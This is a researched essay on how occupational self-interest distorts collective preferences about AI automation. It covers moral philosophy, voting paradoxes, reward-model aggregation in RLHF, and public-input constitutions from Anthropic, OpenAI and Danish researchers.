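Under Dworkin's test, a worker's defense of her own job can count for more than the opinion of an outsider with nothing to gain, although we usually trust the outsider more. A translator's wish to keep her job is personal, so it counts in full, while a neutral outsider's view about whose work deserves to survive doesn't count. A reader's wish for cheaper books is also personal, so outsiders who support automation are not simply meddling.

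The test does not always help workers. It also excludes sympathy for them, such as the shopper's, and part of the public's moral opposition to automating clergy or artists. Personal preferences can still favour automation. In the example of the town's five accountants, the households would save more than the accountants would lose, so adding up the money alone would favour the AI.

Ignoring people's moral views entirely would also be odd when the question is what is right. The translator may have a good argument against AI novels, and a panel can consider it on its merits. Dworkin's reasoning implies only that the panel should not treat the number of people who share her view as a reason in itself.

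### Malice, mistakes and laundered preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi excludes only antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He bases morality on goodwill towards others, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. On this view, a man's wish for AI to replace lawyers doesn't count if he wants it because he would enjoy their humiliation. A lawyer's wish to keep her job does count, even though it keeps her clients' bills high, because she doesn't want it in order to hurt them. According to Chang, Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's broader exclusion of all external preferences.

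It can be hard to tell which preferences are antisocial. A file clerk who has lost her job to AI might say, "If they replaced me, they should replace the lawyers too." She may resent lawyers, or she may be asking for similar cases to be treated alike, which is the principle behind the charge against the illustrator. Harsanyi himself admitted that philosophers lacked a clear criterion for which interests are legitimate.

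He also distinguished people's *manifest preferences*, which their behaviour reveals, from their *true preferences*, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He would count only the true ones. If a household wants AI to do its taxes only because it wrongly thinks the AI never makes mistakes, its manifest preference is for AI, but its true preference may be for an accountant. But someone has to decide what the household would want if it knew better, which is difficult.

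In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) defends leaving some preferences out of collective decisions. Societies usually deal with ugly preferences by giving people rights, which prevent certain results. Goodin would also exclude such preferences from the decision itself, because a government that weighs people's contempt for their neighbours insults those neighbours, even if their rights protect them in the end. One of his justifications is that people might agree to set aside their wishes about each other's lives if everyone else does too. Under such an agreement, the illustrator and the translators would stop voting on whether each other's work should survive.

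This agreement would appeal to people who fear what others think of their work, but less to people in admired jobs. It would also give power to whoever sorts the preferences. A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to classify workers' objections as prejudice and customers' enthusiasm as a legitimate interest. Goodin recognises a similar problem in politics, where officials need enough freedom to override mistaken preferences but not so much that they can ignore citizens.

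Goodin thinks people also launder their own preferences. In collective decisions they tend to put forward public-spirited aims and hold back selfish ones, partly because a single vote so rarely changes the result that they can use it to take a moral stand. When the decision is about automation, they may hold back the wrong preferences. An accountant who is embarrassed to mention her salary may say instead that society needs human accountants. She has replaced a personal preference, which Dworkin would count, with an external one, which he would ignore.

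### The illustrator and the patient

The illustrator wants cheap translations so she can sell more books, and she wants to keep drawing because it is her living and she enjoys it. Both wishes are personal, and both count, as does the translator's wish to keep translating. At least under Scheffler's rule, she does nothing wrong by using AI to translate her own books. She saves the same fee the translator loses, so giving her own interests even a little extra weight is enough to permit it.

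The rule she proposes for publishers is harder to defend. Someone who translates a novel has to find a voice for it, so saying that pictures express an artist's vision wouldn't set illustration apart. A washing machine manual may need no such expression from either its translator or the illustrator who draws its diagrams. If expression is what matters, AI could produce manuals while people translated novels and drew picture books. Illustrators would lose some work under this alternative rule, so supporting it would make it more credible that she isn't simply protecting herself.

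She has a better argument if her books sell too few copies abroad for anyone to pay a translator. AI then provides a translation that would not otherwise exist, and no translator loses work. But she would also have to accept AI pictures in a novel whose author could not have afforded an illustrator.

A patient may want AI rather than a radiologist to read his scan because he expects a quicker and more accurate diagnosis. Radiologists would lose their jobs if hospitals did this for everyone, but his wish concerns his own treatment. He does not contradict himself if he is also a bus driver who hopes that nobody will automate buses.

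The radiologist may warn him that AI misses rare tumours. She has a motive to say so, but if she is right, he may prefer a human by his own standards. The hospital can check by testing AI and radiologists on the same old scans from patients whose diagnosis it now knows. If AI would save many lives, her salary can't justify keeping it out unless *M* is enormous. She could still ask for compensation or retraining, because by Nagel's standard, fair rules must not demand too much of her. If AI is no more accurate and saves each patient only a few dollars, her case for keeping the job is much stronger.

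The patient's preference becomes external if he wants hospitals to use AI even for patients who would rather have a human. A hospital could offer both, but if most patients chose AI, it might no longer be able to afford a radiologist for the rest. The two groups would then be in conflict even though each patient wanted only to choose their own care.

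## What happens when such preferences are added up?

A society can count only legitimate preferences, count them all equally, and still reach a result that nobody wants. A simple model shows how this could happen with automation. In the model, a society has five equally large occupations: accountants, nurses, illustrators, translators and bus drivers. When AI takes over one of them, everyone outside it gains 1, through cheaper or better services, and everyone inside it loses *L*. Each person's gains and losses add up across occupations, and people vote for whatever benefits them.

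### Five popular proposals that hurt everyone

If *L* is 6, the proposal to automate accounting passes 80% to 20%, because only the accountants lose from it. The other four proposals pass by the same margin. Each accountant then gains 1 from the automation of each of the other four occupations and loses 6 from the automation of her own, for a total of 4 − 6 = −2. Everyone else also ends at −2, so everyone would have been better off if none of the proposals had passed.

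Nobody in the model is biased or misinformed. An accountant who votes to automate nursing gains 1 from it whatever happens to accounting, so she has no reason to vote differently. But her vote records only which side she is on, not how much she stands to gain or lose. For every five people, each proposal brings four gains of 1 and one loss of 6, a net loss of 2, but it passes easily because most people gain.

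Letting each occupation veto its own automation would prevent this, but it would cause a different problem when the loss is smaller. If *L* is 3, automating all five occupations leaves everyone at 4 − 3 = +1. However, accountants who veto the automation of accounting save themselves 3, whatever the other occupations do. If every occupation uses its veto for this reason, nothing is automated and everyone stays at 0. The occupations could promise each other not to use their vetoes, but those who kept the promise would gain only if all five did. If only four did, their members would end at 3 − 3 = 0, while members of the fifth would gain 4.

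| Rule | Result if *L* = 3 | Result if *L* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate majority votes | All five pass, everyone at +1 | All five pass, everyone at −2 |
| A veto for each occupation | None passes, everyone at 0 | None passes, everyone at 0 |
| One vote on all five together | Passes, everyone at +1 | Fails, everyone at 0 |

The break-even point is *L* = 4, where each person's loss equals their four gains combined. With *n* equal occupations, the break-even point is *n* − 1, the number of outsiders for each insider. In the earlier accountant example, *L* was 240 ($60,000 divided by $250) and there were 400 households for each accountant, so the town gained overall. If *L* had been 1,000, the town would have lost overall, but the households would have outvoted the accountants just as easily.

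### One vote on the whole package

A single vote on automating all five occupations gives the right answer in both cases. An accountant has to weigh her own loss against the four gains, so she votes no if *L* is 6 and yes if *L* is 3, and so does everyone else. She never has to make this comparison when the votes are separate. Organisers of a public constitution who ask about each occupation in turn and adopt whatever most people support are in effect holding separate votes.

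*Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book on constitutional choice, argues that one can judge a voting rule only by its results over a series of issues.

Popular decisions can add up to an unpopular package. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three proposals. Two voters favour all three proposals, and each of the other three favours only one, different from the others' choices. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, but three of the five voters disagree with two of the three results, so they would vote to reverse all three decisions at once. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). In the more general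 Ostrogorski paradox, a majority prefers some other package, not necessarily the exact opposite, to the one the separate votes produce.

The five-occupation model resembles these paradoxes but has a different cause. Everyone in it gets their way in four votes out of five. Anscombe's paradox cannot occur when the winning side averages at least three-fourths of the vote, and here it averages 80%. It also cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41% of the issues, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023). An accountant and a nurse disagree on two issues out of five, or 40%. Those conditions guarantee that most voters win most of their votes, but a voter can still lose the one that matters most to her.

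Baharav and colleagues also study voters who attach different weights to different issues. If *L* is 6, an accountant would put 60% of her weight on accounting and 10% on each of the other occupations. When votes are counted by weight instead of equally, each proposal loses by 60 to 40. If *L* is 3, each proposal wins by 57 to 43. Weighting the separate votes would therefore give the right answer in both cases, if people reported their weights honestly.

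### A precedent from self-driving cars

Research on self-driving cars has found that people can approve of something for others but reject it for themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about cars that might have to kill either their passenger or pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

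In another survey, 267 participants divided 100 points among ways of programming the car. They did this three times, once for how moral each program was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and once for how likely they were to buy a car with it. The program that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of buying.

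These participants judged themselves and others on the same scale, which the surveys on automating occupations did not ask people to do. They also exempted themselves in what they wanted, but not in what they thought was right. Even participants who imagined a family member in the car with them rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

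This resembles the model with *L* = 3 and a veto for each occupation. Fewer people would die if every car minimised deaths, but each buyer is safer in a car that puts him first. A law that bound everyone would solve this, much as a single vote on the package does in the model. But participants' average support for regulation stayed below the midpoint of the scale, and their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could increase deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

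People may therefore reject a binding package even if they think it is moral. The wording may be partly responsible, because the scenarios described a crash in which the car would sacrifice the participant but left out crashes in which it would save them as a pedestrian. This is like asking accountants about all five proposals but describing only what happens to accounting. People may also act differently from how they say they would. In the virtual driving experiment in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), about half of the participants consistently drove off a cliff to save even one other person, although nobody was in real danger.

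### Unequal size and power

Occupations differ in size. Suppose five occupations make up 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the population, and *L* is 6. Automating all of them still leaves everyone at −2, because each person gains 4 from the other occupations and loses 6 from their own. But the proposals are no longer equally harmful. For every 100 people, automating one of the small occupations brings 90 gains of 1 and 10 losses of 6, a net benefit of 30, while automating the largest brings a net loss of 180.

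The highest total comes from automating only the three small occupations. A vote on automating all five together would fail, so these three would not be automated either. Automating only the three may be unfair, since 70% of people would end at +3 and the rest at −4 unless the winners compensated them. The result also depends on outsiders gaining as much from automating a small occupation as a large one. If their gain rises in proportion to the occupation's size, automating any of the five does more harm than good when *L* is 6.

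Some occupations also have enough political power to exempt themselves. The next table returns to five equal occupations and shows where people end up if the remaining ones are automated:

| Number of exempt occupations | People in exempt occupations | Everyone else if *L* = 3 | Everyone else if *L* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +1 | −2 |
| 1 | +4 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | +3 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | +2 | −2 | −5 |
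| 4 | +1 | −3 | −6 |
| 5 | 0 | – | – |

Each exemption leaves everyone outside that occupation worse off by 1. If *L* is 3, automation benefits everyone when no occupation is exempt, but two exemptions are enough to make it harm the other three-fifths of the population. If exemptions go to the better-paid occupations that Friis and Riley's participants tended to protect, higher-paid workers will keep their jobs and get cheaper services, while lower-paid workers bear the losses.

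A package vote has the advantages described above only if it covers every occupation that AI might take over. If lawmakers use their control of the agenda to leave out their own occupation, the vote no longer compares everyone's loss with everyone's gain.

### Trading votes

Workers without a veto can protect themselves by trading votes, which Americans call logrolling. Accountants might vote against automating nursing and illustration if nurses and illustrators vote against automating accounting. Together the three groups make up 60% of voters, so they can block all three proposals and still pass the ones to automate translation and bus driving (the row with three exemptions in the table).

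If *L* is 6, the trade raises the score of each member of these three occupations from −2 to +2 and lowers that of each translator and bus driver from −2 to −5. The total for five people, one from each occupation, improves from −10 to −4. If *L* is 3, each trader's score rises from +1 to +2, but the others' scores fall from +1 to −2, and the total drops from 5 to 2. Trading lets people give up votes they care little about for ones they care about a lot, but the traders ignore the losses to everyone else.

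*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) shows that everyone can end up worse off when everyone trades votes, even though each trade helps the people who make it. The same can happen in the model with *L* = 3. An accountant who helps save two other occupations in return for saving her own gains 3 and gives up 2. But if overlapping deals save all five occupations, she gives up 4 to save 3, and everyone ends at 0 instead of +1. In a follow-up article with the same title, Uslaner and Davis found that the paradox can also arise when decisions must be unanimous.

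The deals may not last either. When *L* is 6, the translators and bus drivers, who are at −5, can tempt the illustrators away from the accountants and nurses. The new coalition exempts only illustrators and translators, who end at +3, while the bus drivers rise to −4. All three groups do better than before, although the bus drivers then have reason to look for another deal. Casella and Macé (2021) review this research in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and conclude that trading votes is typically inefficient. They find better results when people can move their own votes between decisions.

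### People who change jobs, and people who feel safe

So far, *L* has been the same for everyone in an occupation. Suppose instead that 60% of workers in each occupation can find similar work and lose only 1, while the other 40% still lose 6. Once all five occupations are automated, the first group is at +3 and the second at −2. A vote on the whole package passes 60 to 40. The average person gains 1, but the package vote now has the same weakness as the separate votes, because it doesn't account for how much the minority loses.

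How much workers lose by moving also depends on how many other jobs AI takes over. If AI takes over only accounting, accountants can retrain as translators or bus drivers, and *L* might be 3. A careful study of each proposal would show that it does more good than harm. But if all five pass, the displaced workers have no other jobs to move to, and *L* might rise to 6 for everyone. Each study would have been right about its own proposal, but the net result for society would still be −2.

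The case for a package vote is also weaker if people underestimate the risk to their own work. Suppose *L* is 6, and everyone is sure that AI can take over the other four occupations but thinks there is only a 50% chance that it can take over their own. They expect to gain 4 and lose 0.5 × 6 = 3, so they vote for the package, even though it will leave each of them 2 worse off. They will support it whenever they put their own risk below 4/*L*, which is two-thirds in this case.

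### How AI training counts preferences

AI companies combine many people's choices when they train their models, though they don't hold votes on which occupations to automate. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjusts the AI to produce answers with higher scores. An assistant trained this way may advise a manager on whether to replace her staff.

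The standard method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends on the difference between their scores *r*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by 2 points has a chance of about 88%. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Each choice counts once, whether the rater cares a little or a lot.

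Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this method does when raters' choices depend on *hidden context*, which is information the reward model never receives. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it can keep poorer students from learning how to pay for college.

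They proved that training in such cases ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the other answers. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average share of wins equal to its actual one. An answer's predicted share rises with its score, so the answer that wins most often on average gets the highest score.

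A rater's occupation can be hidden context too. Suppose a manager asks an AI what to do about her firm's bookkeeping, and 20% of the raters who compare the possible answers are bookkeepers:

| Answer | Value to other raters (80%) | Value to bookkeepers (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the bookkeepers with AI | 2 | −10 | −0.4 | 80% |
| Let AI enter the data and keep the bookkeepers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
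| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Replacing the bookkeepers wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. Letting AI enter the data wins 20% against replacement and 100% against changing nothing, for an average of 60%. With changing nothing set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 2.6 for replacement and 1.9 for letting AI enter the data. Training therefore favours replacement, even though it has the lowest average value.

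If bookkeepers lost only 1 by being replaced, instead of 10, automating bookkeeping would have the highest average value, at 1.4. But the raters would make the same choices, so the scores would not change. These are the two cases of the five-occupation model, and the training data is the same in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

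The Borda count matches the ranking by average value if hidden context affects all answers in a similarly random way, as differences in taste about tone might. It goes wrong when one answer badly hurts a particular group, as automation does. Giving extreme preferences less weight, as the Borda count does, can still be sensible, because a small group of fanatics should not decide how an AI behaves.

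The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models generalise from few comparisons. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, some types can give an answer a lower score than one that every rater likes less. They also point out that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win. Replacing the bookkeepers would win both of its votes and so also come first under this rule, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

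### Who the raters are

In the example, 20% of raters are bookkeepers, but a real group of raters might include none. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists how researchers found raters for studies published between 2018 and 2022. The researchers used online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, contractors such as Scale AI and Lionbridge, and platforms they built themselves. None of these methods is designed to match the range of occupations that an AI might affect.

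Raters are also workers, and AI already does part of their job. In constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a written list of principles, so developers need fewer human comparisons. Raters might therefore judge an answer about automating data work differently from one about automating nursing.

### Would a different voting rule help?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should make such decisions using social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. They say that training on people's choices already combines preferences, but in a way that is hard to see and nobody deliberately chose. Using a known rule would make the choice explicit, and they expect the results to be fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted.

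The choice of voting rule can decide the result. In one example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules each produce a different winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result.

Conitzer and colleagues criticise the Borda count in particular because near-copies of an option can change the result. If the AI in the bookkeeping example had produced four versions of "change nothing" instead of one, keeping the bookkeepers would win an average of 84% of its comparisons and overtake replacement, which would stay at 80%, even though no rater had changed their mind. Chatbots produce many answers that differ only in wording, so this problem is likely to be common. Halpern and colleagues describe a solution that gives less weight to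 answers that closely resemble others.

A better rule for combining rankings might still not protect the bookkeepers. When there are only two answers, all three rules in Conitzer and colleagues' example pick the one that most raters prefer, and 80% of raters here prefer replacement. The rankings don't show how much anyone stands to lose, so none of these rules can take it into account.

Halpern and colleagues report how much value can be lost this way if raters sometimes choose the answer they value less, and do so more often when the two are close in value. Raters' choices then give some information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another, but less when they choose more consistently. When η, a measure of this consistency, is large, the best answer can be worth at least about η times as much to the average rater as the one that standard training favours. A newer method, which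 has versions of the model compete for raters' approval instead of giving each answer a score, limits this ratio to about η/2 in the worst case, and no method that gets a single comparison from each rater can do better.

Learning more from each rater would help more than changing the rule. Conitzer and colleagues propose, among other things, training a model to predict each rater's scores from the rater's characteristics, then combining the predictions for a representative sample of the people affected. If occupation were one of these characteristics, it would no longer be hidden. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater instead of one can be enough to work out what different kinds of people value. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how much she cares.

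But raters who know that the strength of their preferences counts have a reason to exaggerate. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 expects two others to give it 6. If she gives it 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the score she wants. Using the median instead of the average would remove this incentive, because the median stays at 6 whichever score she gives. However, the median would also fail to reflect the accountants' losses in the five-occupation model, where the median effect of automating accounting is +1 whether they lose 3 or 600.

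## How do public constitutions treat answers shaped by self-interest?

The organisers of public constitutions have asked people very little about jobs and do not appear to have checked whether people's answers depended on their occupations. Self-interest could still affect the result, mostly when an AI applies a general principle to a particular job.

### Who wrote the first public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. CIP said it wanted public input partly because of AI's effect on how people work.

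For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but not occupation. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. People who use AI at work or fear losing their job to it probably discuss it more, so the filter may have favoured some occupations over others.

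Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants submitted 1,127, of which 275 remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, as well as statements asking for things that a change in the chatbot's principles could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They could have removed "AI should not replace nurses" for the same reason, since a chatbot doesn't decide whom a hospital employs.

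A nurse could vote as a worker, a patient or a citizen, and her vote would look the same in each case. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised data but did not analyse it by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. Without participants' occupations, nobody can tell whether their votes favoured their own work.

### What the threshold does to small occupations

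Polis groups people who vote alike, and in this case it found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

"Collective Constitutional AI" took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723. A statement's score is roughly the product of the two groups' agreement rates, so a statement passes if about 85% of each group agrees, or if everyone in one group and about 72% of the other agree.

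Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but only if Polis treats the small one as a separate opinion group. Suppose accountants make up 1% of each opinion group, and someone proposes that the AI should help businesses do without accountants. If every accountant disagrees and 90% of everyone else agrees, the score is 0.891 × 0.891 = 0.79, and the statement passes. If the accountants had formed a third opinion group, the score would have been close to zero, and they could have blocked the statement, like the occupations with a veto in the voting model.

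The threshold also makes it hard for accountants to get protection from being replaced. If every accountant and 80% of everyone else agreed that the AI should not help businesses replace accountants, the statement would score only 0.64 and fail.

Nobody has tested whether the opinion groups followed occupation, but small occupations are unlikely to have formed their own. If accountants made up 1% of the 1,002 participants, there would have been about ten of them. The 38,252 votes average about 139 for each of the 275 statements, so accountants would have cast only one or two votes on a typical statement. That is too few to show what accountants thought about any single statement, even if the organisers had recorded occupations.

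A high threshold makes sense because everyone who uses the chatbot has to live with its principles, so ones that many people reject should be left out. But Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers who discard examples on which people disagree lose the cases that reveal conflicts of values. They want developers to preserve disagreement among "legitimate stakeholders", which include groups whose welfare a decision materially affects. Accountants would qualify if the question were whether to automate accounting, which is a reason to record their objection whether or not they are right.

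### Jobs in the published principles

Huang and colleagues merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting 75 principles appear in full in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). None mentions jobs, wages or automation. The closest is a preference for answers that treat AI as a tool and do not dismiss "the human process of creativity, credibility, and learning".

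Anthropic's constitution at the time had 58 principles, including one on respecting "rights to work" that came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Three others discouraged the AI from appearing to give medical, financial or specific legal advice, and the legal one added "instead suggest asking a lawyer". Its likely purpose was to prevent harm from bad advice, but such a rule also sends clients to lawyers.

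The public's version contains no such rule, although one of the organisers' 21 opening statements said the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice. Perhaps most participants voted as clients who wanted free advice, or they found such warnings unhelpful. Doctors and lawyers may have voted differently, but there would have been too few of them to change the result.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories tested, including disability. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. None of these tests shows how either model would answer an employer who wants to replace staff.

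### How general principles hide the asymmetry

If someone had proposed that the AI should respect people's livelihoods, illustrators and translators would probably both have agreed, each thinking of their own. The illustrator from the earlier example could support this principle and still think that publishers should replace translators with AI. Her own-work asymmetry would show only if someone asked her about both occupations.

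Participants agreed on most statements, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of common ground on how AI should behave, though they acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Such disagreement could matter for automation. Two statements were left out of the constitution because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Automating accounting raises this conflict if many clients each save a little while a few accountants lose their income. A model would have to resolve the conflict, but the constitution has no principle for doing so.

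*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges. When statutes and earlier cases don't settle a dispute, a judge has to balance the competing interests herself. Similarly, a model that applies a principle about livelihoods has to decide whether the accountants' incomes outweigh the clients' savings, because the people who voted for the principle haven't specified how to weigh them.

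In a small Polis exercise at a 2026 conference in Oxford, support fell when a proposal became more specific. According to Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026), 79% of those who voted agreed that people who lose their jobs to AI deserve practical support in getting another. But only 43% agreed that companies should not be allowed to replace workers unless they help them find new roles, and 43% disagreed. Support for this restriction was 6%, 67% and 86% in the three opinion groups, which would give a score of about 0.03 under Huang and colleagues' formula.

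The exercise had only 61 participants, with eight in the smallest group. The more specific statement changed who would have to provide the help but not whose job was at stake. A better test would ask the same people about livelihoods in general, then about their own occupation and several others.

### OpenAI asks about particular answers

When OpenAI sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, participants judged particular answers instead of voting on principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. OpenAI describes their mix of age, gender, race, education and AI use, but not their mix of occupations.

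Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

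This method could reveal an own-work asymmetry if the requests were about work. If a request asked for advice on replacing a firm's bookkeeper, a participant who was a bookkeeper might give the top rank to an answer that favoured keeping him, and she might mention her own job in her explanation. She might rank the answers differently if the request were about a receptionist. But OpenAI chose the requests, so participants could discuss only the topics those requests raised. OpenAI has published the data, so researchers could search the explanations for participants who mention their occupation.

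Average agreement of 80% can also hide a small occupation's disagreement. If bookkeepers made up 1% of participants and disagreed with all of the model's rankings, while everyone else agreed with 80% of them, the average would still be about 79%.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the new wording brought the rankings closer to participants' rankings. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants widely shared. After an internal review, it adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest because of its principles or practical difficulties. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

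OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another or considering effects on society. If they had judged requests about automating different jobs this way, the results would have had the same weakness as separate votes on each occupation.

In a follow-up, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released *CoVal*, a dataset that records why people prefer one answer to another. It pairs contested requests with crowdsourced criteria, and scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had set aside for testing. The criteria could help separate knowledge of a job from fear of losing it. One bookkeeper might want an answer to mention the errors AI makes with invoices, while another wants it to protect existing jobs. But if Goodin is right that people tend to hold back selfish aims in collective decisions, some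 bookkeepers will mention the errors because they fear for their jobs.

### A constitution that records disagreement

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, proposes a way to keep minority views in the constitutions of publicly run national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of developers and citizens decides on them and revises the document regularly.

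The committee marks each provision as *settled*, *contested* or *underdetermined*. A settled provision is one that people accept without serious objection. A contested one has a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supports each and why. An underdetermined one is deliberately left open until someone uses the model, for example because laws differ between countries.

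To have a provision marked as contested, its opponents must show that a group shares the disagreement, that it persists after informed discussion, and that it concerns values rather than facts. Accountants could meet these conditions by arguing that cheaper tax returns don't justify destroying their livelihoods, but not by arguing only that AI makes too many mistakes, because evidence could settle that. This process could therefore preserve a small occupation's objection that a consensus threshold would exclude, without requiring the accountants to prove that their motives were unselfish.

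Once an objection is preserved, Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could present both views, follow the main version unless an organisation chooses the minority one, or leave the decision to a person. If a tax office that was replacing its accountants chose the version it preferred, the accountants' objection might remain in the constitution but have no effect on that office.

### Why self-interest is different from malice

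Beltoft and colleagues tested their process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, made up half of developers and half of citizens drawn by lot. Honest committee members correctly judged whether a provision was harmful 85% of the time, while malevolent ones voted to admit harmful provisions 95% of the time. A provision needed votes from at least half the committee.

The researchers counted a run as successful if at least 90% of the provisions in the final text were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded when up to 55% of citizens were malevolent and tried to insert harmful provisions. The researchers summarise this as robustness against 50% bad actors if 75% of the committee has good intentions. The two percentages are consistent because they assumed that all the developers were well-intentioned, so if half of the citizens are malevolent, those citizens hold about a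 quarter of the committee's seats on average.

The simulation is little help in understanding self-interest, because it assumes that honest people all want the same thing and make mistakes independently. On average, 7 or 8 of 50 honest members would misjudge a harmful provision, so the committee would almost never approve it. Suppose instead that the 50 members come in equal numbers from the five occupations of the voting model, and someone proposes that the national AI should help employers replace accountants. As in that model, the proposal could pass by 40 to 10 even if it did more harm than good, although nobody on the committee wanted to harm anyone.

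Unlike a malevolent member, who is unreliable on every subject, a self-interested member may also be unreliable on only a few. An accountant may judge proposals about privacy or medical advice as fairly as anyone. Excluding her because she is partial about accounting would lose her judgement on everything else and her knowledge of the job.

Self-interested people could overload the committee too. In another version of the simulation, malevolent citizens flooded it with false claims of disagreement. This did less damage to the text but left a long queue, because the committee could handle only 20 items per round. Sincere claims could also create a long queue. If workers in each of the 940 occupations in Friis and Riley's survey submitted one request to mark the automation of their own work as contested, the committee would need 47 of the simulation's 100 rounds to handle them. Beltoft and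 colleagues did not model separate groups of citizens, so their results don't show how the committee would handle such requests.

Giving developers more seats would not solve this. In the simulation, the text stayed almost free of harmful provisions when developers held at least 75% of seats, however many citizens were malevolent. But developers also have a stake in automation, since they want people to use their model. A committee they dominate could resist sabotage and still favour automation. Beltoft and colleagues also note that such a committee would leave citizens with less power.

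### Agents that speak for members of the public

Few people have time to sit on such committees, so researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind have tested AI agents that take their place. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviews a person about a policy and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. Another AI drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion.

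In the main study, 746 Americans took part in this process and two others. In one they joined the discussion themselves, and in the other they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, their satisfaction averaged 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

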